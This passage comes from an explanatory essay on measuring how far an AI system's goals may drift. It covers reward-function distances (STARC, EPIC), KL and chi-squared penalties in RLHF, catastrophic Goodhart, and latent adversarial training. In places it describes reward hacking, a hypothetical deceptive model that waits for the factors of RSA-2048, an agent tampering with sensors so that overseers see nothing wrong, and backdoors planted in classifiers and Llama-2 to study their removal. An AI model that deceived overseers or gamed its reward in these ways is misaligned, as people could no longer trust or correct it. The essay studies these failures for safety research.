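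For conduct, the training pairs would be situations that call for the same action, such as the disk request and its reworded version. Wong and Kolter check whether a learned set contains a close approximation of each real changed example and whether it gives those examples a high enough probability. These checks would not be enough for conduct, because they don't show that everything else in the set keeps the correct answer. This is a minor concern with lighting, since a change in lighting rarely changes the correct label. But a generator trained on reworded instructions might drop the word "not", and the result would still be a close approximation by most measures. Finding such errors would take more human judgements, especially of the unusual cases an attacker would look for.

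It might also be possible to train for robustness without an explicit description of the set. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* raises this question because such a method could handle abstract sets, such as all pictures that the human eye cannot tell apart. Success is still measured by how often the model errs on the worst input in the set, so there must be a fact about what belongs to the set, even if the training algorithm never receives it as a formula.

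Another reply is that a perturbation set need not be a ball. Wong and Kolter's examples include rotated pictures, sentences with substituted words and traffic signs with graffiti. Seshia and colleagues describe a rule that uses no distance. A designer divides the possible inputs into groups and requires the same output throughout each group. A car detector, for example, must give the same answer wherever the car is in the picture. For the disk agent, one group might contain all the ways to make the same request about the same machine. The situation with the note would belong to a different group, however short the note is.

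Drawing the boundaries between groups still requires value judgements, but simpler ones. The designer decides whether one kind of difference should affect the agent's conduct, rather than assigning a weight to every possible difference. Tests that change a circumstance and check whether conduct stays the same depend on such decisions.

A rule can also specify the direction in which conduct should change. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a loan-approval network. If one applicant has a higher income than another and is otherwise identical, the network should not reject the first and accept the second. A similar rule for the disk agent would be that stronger evidence that a folder is irreplaceable must never make deletion more likely. This rule covers the note, and a tester can check it without knowing the right action in either situation.

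Boetius and Leue show how to express several rules about pairs of inputs, including this kind of one-directional rule, so that existing verification programs can check them over all possible inputs. Their one-directional rule compares the size of one chosen number in each input. The evidence in a written note is not a single number, so the disk rule would be much harder to state formally.

Rules about pairs also fail to rule out an agent that behaves equally badly in both situations. An agent that deletes every folder it finds, whatever the notes inside say, satisfies the rule about evidence because the probability of deletion never rises. It also passes any test that requires the same conduct in two situations. To rule out such an agent, someone has to supply at least one situation in which deletion is known to be wrong.

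## Distances between reward functions

To build a set of changed goals, a developer needs to measure how far apart two goals are. The most developed proposals measure the distance between reward functions. They come from reward learning, in which developers train a network to predict the right reward from people's choices or demonstrations, because writing the reward by hand is too hard. To judge such a method, developers have to measure how far the learned reward function is from the true one.

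*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduces a family of distances for this purpose. It proves that a small distance between the learned and true reward functions limits how much an agent can lose by following the learned one. Researchers had to assume the similar claim for images, that a small distance keeps the correct label the same.

### Why L_2 distance fails

In a finite environment, a reward function is a list of numbers, one for each combination of a state, an action and the state that follows. Two such lists have an L_2 distance, just as two images do, but that distance is a poor guide to how differently agents optimizing the two reward functions would behave.

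Suppose an environment has one state and three actions, whose true rewards are 1, 0.9 and −1.9. Multiplying all three by 100 doesn't change how they rank policies, but the L_2 distance between the old and new rewards is about 230. If the true rewards were instead a thousandth of their original size, the L_2 distance between them and their negatives would be less than 0.005, even though the two reward functions would rank policies in opposite orders.

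This happens because a reward-maximising agent responds only to the ranking, which does not depend on the scale of the numbers. Images don't have this problem, since their pixel values have a fixed scale.

Skalse and colleagues criticise two ways of evaluating learned rewards without measuring a distance. Checking the rewards on test data shows only that they are accurate on similar data, but an agent that optimises them will move into different situations. Training an agent on the learned rewards and scoring it by the true ones takes a lot of computation, and if the score is poor, it is hard to tell whether the rewards or the training were at fault.

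### Building a STARC metric

A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metric removes differences between two reward functions that never affect the ranking of policies, rescales what is left, and measures the distance between the results.

Two kinds of difference have to be removed. One is potential shaping, which gives the agent a bonus for reaching a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. Agents usually discount future rewards, so that a reward one step later counts for only a fraction γ as much. Suppose γ is 0.9, and an agent gets 9 extra points for entering a room and loses 10 for leaving it on the next step. When the agent enters, the later loss counts as 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the two cancel. In general, potential shaping assigns any number Φ(s) to each state s and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by

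γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The other kind, called S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible results of one action. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 for each state has the same expected value as 2 for one and 0 for the other.

Two reward functions rank all policies the same way if and only if they differ by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Each reward function therefore belongs to a large family of equivalent ones, and a STARC metric picks one member to represent each family. One option is the member with the smallest L_2 norm. In the one-state example, potential shaping can only add the same constant to every reward, so the smallest member is the one whose rewards average zero. The true rewards of 1, 0.9 and −1.9 already average zero.

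Dividing by the norm then removes differences of scale. The norm of the true rewards is √(1 + 0.81 + 3.61), or about 2.33, so the standardised rewards are about 0.43, 0.39 and −0.82. Multiplying the original rewards by 100 would give the same result.

Finally, the metric measures the distance between the two standardised lists. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses half the L_2 distance. On this scale, two reward functions are 0 apart if they rank policies the same way, 1 apart if they rank them in the opposite order, and about 0.71 apart if their standardised lists are at right angles.

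Suppose three actions have true rewards of 1, 0.9 and −1.9, and the learned rewards are 0.9, 1 and −1.9. Both sets average zero and have an L_2 norm of about 2.33. The differences between them are 0.1, −0.1 and 0, which have an L_2 norm of 0.141. Dividing this by 2.33 and halving the result gives a STARC distance of about 0.03. An agent that follows the learned rewards takes the second action instead of the first and loses 0.1 in true reward, which is about 3 percent of the 2.9 difference between the best and worst actions.

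The table compares several possible sets of learned rewards with the same true rewards.

| Learned rewards | L_2 distance | STARC distance | Loss from taking the top-rated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 90, −190 | 230.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9, 1, −1.9 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 1, −1.9, 0.9 | 3.96 | 0.85 | 0% |
| 1, 0.9, 1.1 | 3.00 | 0.96 | 100% |
| −0.001, −0.0009, 0.0019 | 2.33 | 1 | 100% |

The L_2 distance is largest for a harmless set of rewards. The STARC distance is small for the harmless and nearly harmless sets and large for the disastrous ones. Because of the kind of regret a STARC metric tracks, the distance is also large for the set 1, −1.9, 0.9, even though that set leads the agent to the right action.

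### The bounds on regret

Write J₁(π) for the total discounted reward that a policy π can expect under the true reward function R₁, and J₂(π) for the same total under the learned one, R₂. Suppose an agent switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂ because R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly. Skalse and colleagues proved that for every STARC metric d there is a constant U such that

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

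The left side is the regret, which is the true reward lost in the switch. The bracket on the right is the gap between the best and worst policies, so the bound limits the regret relative to that gap.

The bound applies to every switch between policies that does not lower the average learned reward, including switches between two mediocre policies. In the example with a STARC distance of 0.03, an agent could switch from always taking the first action to taking the second action 28 times in 29 and the third action once in 29. Both policies average 0.9 under the learned rewards, but the average true reward falls from 1 to about 0.80, a loss of nearly 7 percent of the range. This is the largest loss that any such switch can cause in this example, and it is about twice the loss from taking the top-rated action.

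This also explains the large distance for the rewards 1, −1.9, 0.9. An agent that finds the best action loses nothing. But if the first action were unavailable, or the agent were improving step by step and had not found it yet, the learned rewards would lead it to choose the third action over the second and lose 2.8. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this definition of regret is fairly strong and that a weaker one might give a more permissive distance.

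There is also a lower bound. For some constant L > 0 and any two reward functions, there is a policy switch that doesn't lower expected return under the learned reward R₂ but lowers J₁ by at least L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂). A large STARC distance therefore means that some switch that looks acceptable under R₂ would cause a large loss under R₁.

Any other distance with both an upper and a lower bound of this kind must agree with the STARC metrics up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues conclude that they have essentially settled how to measure the distance between reward functions. The result is strong, but constant factors can matter a great deal. L_2 and L_∞ also agree up to a constant factor on CIFAR-10 pictures, where the L_2 distance is between 1 and √3,072 (about 55) times the L_∞ distance, but an L_2 ball and an L_∞ ball allow very different changes to a picture.

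### How EPIC differs

Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced an older distance, EPIC, in 2020. EPIC also removes potential shaping and differences of scale, then measures how closely the two standardised reward functions correlate over a chosen distribution of states and actions. In the one-state example, with equal weight on each action, EPIC gives 0.03, the same as STARC.

The two distances differ when an action can have several results, because EPIC does not remove S′-redistribution. It treats a reward of 1 for each of two equally likely results as different from 2 for one and 0 for the other, although an agent that maximises expected reward would act the same under the two rewards. Skalse and Abate point out that differences of this kind alone can bring the EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1, so a large EPIC distance may not reflect any difference in behaviour.

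EPIC has an upper bound on regret, but the bound is proportional to the L_2 norm of the true rewards rather than to the gap in return between the best and worst policies. The norm can be very large even when the gap is tiny, for example after heavy potential shaping, and the bound then doesn't rule out even the worst policy.

Skalse and colleagues also tested how well each distance predicted regret across 49,152 pairs of reward functions, using random environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC metric that was otherwise built the same way. Using L_1 norms in the STARC metric raised its correlation to 0.873.

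EPIC has one advantage over STARC for a developer who doesn't know where a system will be used. Its distance does not depend on how the environment works, and its upper bound, though weak, holds in every environment. A STARC distance applies only to the environment it was calculated for.

### A ball of reward functions

Suppose a developer uses all reward functions within a STARC distance ε of the true one as a perturbation set. The upper bound proves that an agent optimizing any of them loses at most Uε times the gap between the highest and lowest achievable true return. This gives the set one advantage over a norm ball around an image, where the equivalent property, label preservation, is assumed rather than proved.

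To draw a ball of similar reward functions around the true one, a developer must already know the true one. A person can label a photograph with a single judgement, but a reward function has to score every possible step. A developer who had the whole function could train the system on it directly. Researchers can still use the STARC distance for its original purpose, which is to test a reward-learning method on problems where they already know the true rewards before applying it elsewhere.

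Even when both reward functions are known, the distance between them is difficult to measure in a large environment. Skalse and colleagues tried it on Reacher, a simulated task in which an arm has to reach a target. They did not halve the distances, so the scale ran from 0 to 2. A reward function that differed from the true one only by potential shaping should have been at distance 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates were 1.26 for a reward function with a second target, 1.38 for a random one, and 1.71 instead of 2 for the negative of the true one. The order was right, so the estimates could be used to rank learned reward functions. However, they could not show whether a reward function is within a small distance of the true one, because even an equivalent one was estimated to be 0.90 away.

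Changing only the environment can also move the distance between two reward functions from 0 to 1. Skalse and Abate describe an agent on a grid with a slippery floor, where an attempt to go right moves it straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One reward function could give 1 point for each of these moves and −1 for their mirror images to the left. Another could give −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give an average of 1 point for an attempt to go right, and they agree about every other action too, so their STARC distance is 0. If the floor dries and the agent always goes straight, the first rewards going right and the second rewards going left, so the distance becomes 1.

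Skalse and colleagues do not consider this dependence a serious limitation, because a developer can calculate the distance for the environment in which the system will work. Some STARC metrics need only samples from that environment, not a full description of it. This answer works well for a known environment, but a misaligned goal often becomes apparent only because the environment has changed, as happened when the coin was moved in CoinRun.

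In CoinRun, the designers' reward function was correct, so the STARC distance between the training reward and the intended one was zero in every environment, but the agent still ran past the coin. A STARC metric compares two reward functions that someone has written down or trained, and a trained agent may not contain either of them. A developer would have to work out which reward function describes what the agent pursues before placing the agent inside or outside the ball.

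### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. It relies on a behavioural model, a formula for how an agent with given rewards would act. The simplest model assumes the agent always acts optimally. Another common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes the agent usually takes better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. The probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the highest total reward the agent can expect after taking that action and β sets how strongly it favours better actions.

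Many reward functions can produce the same optimal behaviour. In the three-action example, an optimal agent takes the first action whether its rewards are 1, 0.9 and −1.9 or 1, −1.9 and 0.9, even though these two reward functions are 0.85 apart.

A noisier agent reveals more about its reward function, because the frequency of each action shows how much the agent values it. With perfect data and the right model, Boltzmann-rational behaviour is enough to recover the ranking of all policies. Skalse and Abate proved that an approximate match in behaviour is not enough to recover an approximately correct reward function. Under Boltzmann rationality, or any other model in which behaviour changes continuously with the rewards, two reward functions can produce arbitrarily similar behaviour even though they rank policies in almost opposite orders.

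Two reward functions can be far apart in STARC distance even when they lead to almost the same behavior. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 chooses among three actions with rewards of 10.01, 10 and 9.99. It takes them 33.7, 33.3 and 33.0 percent of the time. Reversing the order of the rewards reverses the percentages. An observer would need tens of thousands of actions to tell the two agents apart reliably, but the STARC distance between their reward functions is 1. Ruling out reward functions with very small numbers would not help, because all of these rewards are close to 10.

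As long as both agents remain this indecisive, they do almost the same things, so the mistake is harmless. It becomes serious if a developer infers the wrong rewards and trains a more capable system to maximise them, because that system would always take the action the original agent liked least.

Skalse and Abate also considered small errors in the behavioural model itself. Suppose a person discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.89 per step, but the observer assumes 0.9. Suppose the person also gains 890 points for entering a room and loses 1,000 for leaving it on the next step. For this person the two cancel, since 0.89 × 1,000 = 890, so the extra rewards do not affect behaviour. With a factor of 0.9 they would leave a net loss of 10, and scaling up both rewards can make that loss arbitrarily large. The observer sees the same behaviour with or without the extra rewards, and so infers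 the same reward function in both cases, which must be badly wrong in at least one of them.

By the general theorem, if the discount rate is wrong by any amount, no model of the usual kind can guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 from the true rewards. The same holds if the observer is slightly wrong about how the environment responds to actions. But an error in β does not harm the Boltzmann model, because β affects how consistently the agent follows its preferences, not which policies it prefers.

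These worst-case theorems show that badly mistaken inferences are possible, not that they are common. Skalse and Abate suggest that it might help to consider only plausible reward functions, such as simple ones, provided that the true one is among them. Their longer treatment, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred rewards, but the errors shrank as the models improved. A better model can therefore still be worth having. But there is no guarantee that nearly correct behaviour comes from a nearly correct goal, and a perturbation set of goals would need that guarantee before anyone could apply it to a trained system.

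### Low average error and high regret

Developers of reward models usually measure the average error on a set of examples, which is simpler than a STARC distance. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2024) proves that a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, however low, there are realistic sets of examples on which a reward function can achieve that level and still lead an agent to a very bad policy.

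The three-action example shows why. Suppose the first two actions make up 99.9 percent of the data and the harmful third action makes up 0.1 percent. The learned rewards 1, 0.9 and 1.1 are exactly right for the two common actions and wrong by 3 for the rare one, so their average error is 0.003. An agent that maximises them always takes the third action and loses the full difference between the best and worst true rewards. The learned rewards 0.9, 1 and −1.9 have an average error of about 0.1, more than thirty times as large, but an agent that maximises them loses only 3 percent of that difference.

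In this example, an average error below 0.0029 would rule out the disaster, because the learned reward for the third action could not then exceed the rewards for the others. A low average error proves less when the dangerous case is rarer in the data. If the third action made up only one example in a million, the error would have to be a thousand times lower to rule out the disaster.

STARC distances avoid this weakness because they ignore how often an action appears in the training data. They assign 0.96 to the disastrous rewards and 0.03 to the nearly harmless ones. However, calculating these distances requires the true reward for the rare action, which the developer does not have. Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems remain when developers penalise an agent for moving away from a reference policy.

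### Whether a small error in values is catastrophic

A long-running dispute about AI risk depends on how to measure an error in values, although the people involved have seldom put it that way. In the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by anything other than a detailed inheritance of human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. In one of his examples, a mind with nearly all human values except boredom might replay one perfect experience forever. In another, a mind might want the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends but not care whether either happened. Yudkowsky concedes that losing a single value would not always be fatal, but he argues that there is more than one value whose loss alone would be.

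*Complexity of value*, a short entry on the Alignment Forum, compares this to dialing a telephone number. Someone who gets nine of the ten digits in a friend's number right does not reach a person who is 90 percent similar to that friend.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that these examples remove a whole component of human values, so they are weak evidence about smaller errors. Human faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face, but networks trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, much as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom. Grace expects a system that learns values from many examples to make only slight errors, perhaps giving satisfaction a little too much weight relative to joy, and finds it hard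 to see why such errors would be disastrous.

Grace also points out that people's values differ, even after careful thought. Human values therefore cover a region rather than a single point. If an AI system's values fell inside that region, a future shaped by the system need not be worse than one shaped by other people.

Grace's argument comes close to proposing a perturbation set for goals. It includes a starting point, a natural limit on size and a reason to care about what lies inside, but no rule for deciding whether a particular system's values belong to the set. Grace uses d for the gap between a trained system's values and human values, and argues that more data would shrink it, but does not define how to measure it. Grace also makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share human values, since its real values could be almost anything.

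Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that some small errors are harmless, namely those that keep a system's score for every possible state of the world within ε of the true score. The system might overrate its top-scoring state by ε and underrate the truly best state by ε, so choosing its top-scoring state loses at most 2ε. Such scores lie in an L_∞ ball of radius ε around the true scores, which is safe as long as ε is small compared with the range of the scores.

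They doubt that real errors would look like this. They expect a learned goal to be almost perfect in ordinary situations and completely wrong in some unusual ones. Their main example is a system that tampers with the sensors people use to watch it, so that everything appears fine. A reward function learned from human approval might be accurate in every ordinary case and still give the tampering a high score. The error is tiny when averaged over ordinary cases, but its largest value is enormous.

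Jenner and Treutlein apply the same distinction to faces. A network that generates faces produces ones typical of its training data, whereas a system that pursues a goal searches for whatever scores highest. If someone searches for the picture that a face-recognition network rates most face-like, the result does not look like a face. That picture is an adversarial example, and an agent that optimises a learned score of outcomes risks finding one too.

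A defender of the analogy can reply that nobody has to use a network this way. Face generators work well because they stay close to real photographs, and a planning system might likewise choose among plans similar to ones people have already judged good. But this limits the system to fairly familiar plans, and people often want advanced AI for problems that such plans haven't solved.

Whether a small error in values is catastrophic can depend on how distance is measured, and much of the disagreement comes from using different distances. The telephone comparison uses the number of wrong components, as the L_0 norm uses the number of changed pixels, so losing boredom is a small change because it is only one item on the list. Grace's comparison with faces uses how closely typical examples resemble the real thing. By that standard, losing boredom is a large change that training would probably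 avoid. Jenner and Treutlein use the largest error in any state, which makes sensor tampering a large change even if it almost never appears in the data.

Using STARC distances would settle part of the dispute by definition. A small STARC distance guarantees a small loss relative to what is at stake, so a catastrophic error in values cannot count as small. Whether training will produce systems within a small distance of human values remains an open question, and the examples of faces and telephone numbers do not resolve it.

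The distance between two reward functions also depends on what the system can do. Suppose an AI agent has learned a person's tastes in food perfectly but not that the person gets bored of repeated meals. If the agent chooses a single meal, the omission makes no difference, and the STARC distance from the person's real preferences is zero. The distance is large if the agent chooses every meal for ten years, because it would serve the same favourite dish each time.

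Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, similarly ties the danger to how hard a system optimises. He imagines systems that try to be helpful, harmless and honest but have slightly odd ideas of what those words mean. It is unclear how hard such a system would have to optimise before its behaviour departed sharply from what people wanted. A developer may therefore be able to make a flawed goal less dangerous by restricting what the system can do or how far it can depart from familiar behaviour, without bringing the goal closer to the right one.

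## Limits on changes to a model's outputs, activations or weights

The developer of a language model usually has no reward function that describes what the model pursues, so a STARC distance can't place the model inside or outside a ball. The developer can, however, measure how far the model's outputs, activations or weights have moved from those of an earlier version. A limit on any of these distances defines a set of changed models around one that people have already tested. Developers can compute such a set for real systems, but it is less clear whether two models inside it must have similar goals.

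### The KL penalty on outputs

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model predicts how people would judge each reply, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its replies get higher predicted ratings. Because the reward model is less reliable on unfamiliar replies, the developer also penalises the language model for moving away from a reference policy, usually the same model before RLHF.

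The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For a trained policy π and a reference policy π₀, it is

D_KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln(π(a) / π₀(a))

where the sum runs over the possible actions a. The unit is the nat, and the divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. (It isn't strictly a distance, because swapping the two policies changes the result.) Training then maximises the expected reward minus β · D_KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers often adjust β during training to keep the divergence near a target, which makes the penalty work much like a ball around the reference policy.

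Take the agent that clears disk space. Suppose the reference policy deletes a user's only backup once in a million requests, and the trained policy does so once in a hundred. The sum has one term for deleting the backup and one for everything else:

0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99 / 0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082

The disaster has become ten thousand times more common, but the divergence is only about 0.08 nats. A harmless change can produce a much larger divergence. If the reference policy opens 10 percent of its replies with "Sure" and 90 percent with "Of course", and training swaps those percentages, the divergence is 1.76 nats.

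KL is so small for the first change because it multiplies each logarithm by how often the trained policy takes the action, and logarithms grow slowly. Even if the reference policy had deleted the backup only once in a trillion requests, the rise to one in a hundred would give a KL of just 0.22 nats. A KL limit prevents an agent from always doing something the reference policy rarely does, since deleting the backup on every request would give 13.8 nats with the original reference policy. But it gives little protection against actions that do serious harm even if they happen only occasionally.

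### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when a KL penalty keeps an imperfect reward model from doing damage. They write the learned reward as the sum of the true utility and an error. Whether the penalty prevents damage depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, and light-tailed otherwise.

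Suppose a trained policy mostly copies the reference policy but occasionally produces a reply with an enormous reward. The table gives its KL divergence from the reference policy, in nats, under two assumptions about how often the reference policy produces such replies. In both cases, the average reward rises by at least about 10.

| What the trained policy does | Cost if rewards above t have probability 1/t³ (heavy tail) | Cost if they have probability e^−t (light tail) |
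|---|---|---|
| Earns over 1,000 on one reply in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| Earns over 1,000,000 on one reply in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

If the errors have a heavy tail, the policy can achieve the same gain with less KL divergence by relying on rarer and larger errors, whereas with a light tail it still needs about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues proved the general result that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any average reward, however high, and any KL limit, however small, some policy achieves that reward within the limit. If the true utility is light-tailed, so that the extreme rewards come from errors, such a policy has about the same utility as the reference policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law.

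The result is milder than its name suggests, because the optimisation achieves nothing but does no great harm. The same theorem is more worrying when applied to losses. If the harm an agent can do is heavy-tailed, then however tight the KL limit, some policies within it have enormous expected harm.

Kwa and colleagues point out that these policies are only one family among those that score well, so training won't necessarily find them. They also proved a more hopeful result for cases where error and utility are independent and both light-tailed. If utility also has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets it rise without limit.

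To find out which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models by scoring 30,000 random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed, but one was ambiguous. They also searched for strings with unusually high rewards. The highest-scoring string they found was so improbable that producing it in 1 percent of replies would require 13.35 nats of divergence from the original model and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2,000 possible strings.

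Even light-tailed errors can mislead training if they depend on the quality of the reply. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the reward model makes errors only on replies of middling quality. Middling replies with large errors then get the highest rewards, so a search for high rewards finds them instead of the best replies. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why true performance fell in earlier experiments when training pushed the learned reward too far. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain the success of RLHF so far.

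A developer could prevent catastrophic Goodhart by capping the reward, but the cap may distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to avoid larger losses if every loss beyond some point counted the same.

### A divergence with a guarantee

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, obtained a guarantee by using a different divergence. They require only that the proxy, meaning the reward a developer can optimise, correlate with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as everyone drives normally. When they trained self-driving cars to maximise it, the cars blocked the on-ramps of a highway, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still.

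Their penalty uses the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which for a single choice of action is

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a)² / π₀(a) − 1

This penalises a rare action much more heavily once it becomes common, because it uses the ratio of the two probabilities rather than its logarithm.

| Change from the reference policy to the trained policy | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the only backup: one in a million to one in 100 | 0.08 | 100 |
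| Replies in Latin for no reason: one in a million to one in 100 | 0.08 | 100 |
| Opens with "Sure" instead of "Of course": 10% to 90% | 1.76 | 7.1 |
| Deletes the only backup: one in 100 to three in 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The χ² divergence measures how unusual a new behaviour is for the reference policy, not how harmful it is. It is larger for the new habit of deleting backups than for the change of wording, which matches how a user would rank them. But it is just as large for replying in Latin, and almost zero when a bad habit that the reference policy already had becomes three times as frequent.

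Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy, and measure improvements in both rewards in standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

If r is 0.9 and χ² is 100, the square root is about 4.4, so the formula guarantees a true improvement only if the proxy reward rises by more than about 4.4 standard deviations.

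The guarantee works because a high correlation limits how wrong the proxy can be about rare actions. An agent that deletes the backup 1 percent of the time could raise its average proxy reward by 4.4 only if the proxy overstated the reward for deletion by about 440 standard deviations. Even if deletion made up only one in a million of the actions used to measure the correlation, an error that large would account for all the variation in the proxy that a correlation of 0.9 leaves unexplained.

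A developer would have to estimate r from a sample of judged cases. A sample of ten thousand would probably contain no case in which the agent deletes the only backup, so the estimated correlation could be too high, in which case the guarantee would fail. The theorem also covers only actions that the reference policy sometimes takes, and it doesn't ensure that the developer can find a policy with a guaranteed improvement.

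Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the penalty to compare the two policies' occupancy measures, which record how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares the policies' choices in each situation, but small differences in choice can add up when an agent acts over many steps. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that usually gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy left patients' blood glucose far outside the healthy range. Kwa and colleagues note that KL remains weak even when applied to occupancy measures, so the choice of divergence still matters.

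In the diabetes simulation, where the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin, the reference policy scored −72.6 thousand by the true reward. Optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered the score to −599.0 thousand, while a KL penalty on actions kept it at −73.4 thousand. A χ² penalty on occupancy raised it to −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand of a policy trained on the true reward. In a language model test that used a larger reward model as the true reward, χ² scored only slightly higher than KL (16.94 compared with 16.81). These scores use the best penalty strength for each method, which a developer would find harder to choose without the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

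Both penalties compare behaviour only in situations that arise in training. On CoinRun's training levels, an agent that seeks the coin and one that seeks the end of the level may behave identically, and both divergences would then be zero. A limit on outputs can therefore stop a policy from drifting into strange behaviour, but it may not distinguish between policies with different goals.

### Searching for bad situations without building them

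To find such a hidden difference, a developer has to produce the situation that reveals it, and sometimes nobody can. Evan Hubinger's 2019 post *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* gives an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A deceptive model could behave well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. No adversary could write that input during training, but someone might publish the factors after the model's release.

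Christiano proposed making the adversary's task easier by letting it supply a description of an input, which Hubinger calls a pseudo-input, instead of a complete input. One example is "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The allowed descriptions must make any bad behaviour easy to find, but a good model must still be able to behave acceptably under all of them. This rules out a description such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave acceptably under it.

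These two conditions limit which descriptions are allowed, as a perturbation set limits which changes are allowed, but they don't define a distance. Hubinger thought a fixed boundary between allowed and forbidden descriptions might be unnatural, and suggested weighting each description by how likely it is to come true after release. That weighting requires a good estimate of what the model will encounter, which is also hard to get.

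Another way to relax the search is to change the model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. In *Latent Adversarial Training*, a 2022 post, Adam Jermyn imagines an adversary called the Surgeon that can change them. If the deceptive model has an internal switch that turns on when the factors appear in its input, the Surgeon can turn it on without knowing the factors.

The Surgeon needs limits because it could otherwise make any model fail. For example, it could make a model write "kill" by pushing the last layer towards that word. Jermyn suggests barring the Surgeon from changing the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10 percent of the activations in any other layer, and limiting the size of each change. The right limits would come from trial and error. If the Surgeon always won, the limits would be too loose.

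A commenter on the post objected that limiting the size of each change could defeat the purpose. If the switch is a single activation that is normally tiny but huge when the factors appear, a small change won't flip it. The Surgeon would have to make many small changes earlier in the network, which might be as hard as finding the factors. The commenter suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones. This replaces an L_∞ limit with an L_1 limit, and which one works depends on how the network stores its switch.

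### Latent adversarial training in practice

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, turned the idea into a training method. They split a network into a first part f, which turns the input into activations, and a second part g, which turns the activations into an output. The objective is

min over θ of Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

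Adversarial training on activations uses the same min-max problem as adversarial training on images, except that the attacker adds the perturbation δ to the activations instead of the pixels. Projected gradient descent (PGD) can search the ball of allowed perturbations in both cases.

Casper and colleagues hope that a model trained to withstand changes to its activations will also behave well in situations nobody foresaw. Their threat model is unusual because they don't expect anyone to tamper with the activations of a released model. Some activations in the ball can't come from any real input, so the training may cover more than it needs to.

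Since the input stays the same, the correct output y seems to stay the same. But the ball around one request's activations may include the activations of another request that needs a different answer. For example, the activations for a question about how to kill a frozen program might be fairly close to those for a question about how to kill a person. If the attacker can turn one set of activations into the other, the rest of the network cannot distinguish the two questions. Training with too large a radius would then have the same drawback as excessive invariance in image classifiers, and the model might refuse harmless requests.

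Casper and colleagues tested the method on images and text. They planted backdoors, which are hidden triggers that cause a particular wrong output, and then trained on data without the triggers. On ImageNet, their method gave a better trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness than adversarial training. By their measure, the improvement was 68 percent greater against 18 unfamiliar attacks, but only 1.5 percent against backdoors triggered by natural features. In a text classifier, the advantage was about 1 percent.

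Results for the chatbot Llama-2-7b-chat were mixed. Latent adversarial training removed the same backdoors better than ordinary adversarial training with one data set and worse with another. Some training runs made a backdoor more entrenched. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that "it is difficult to interpret the meaning of the perturbation size" or to choose it in a principled way. They also tried adjusting the distance to account for neurons' different ranges, with no clear effect.

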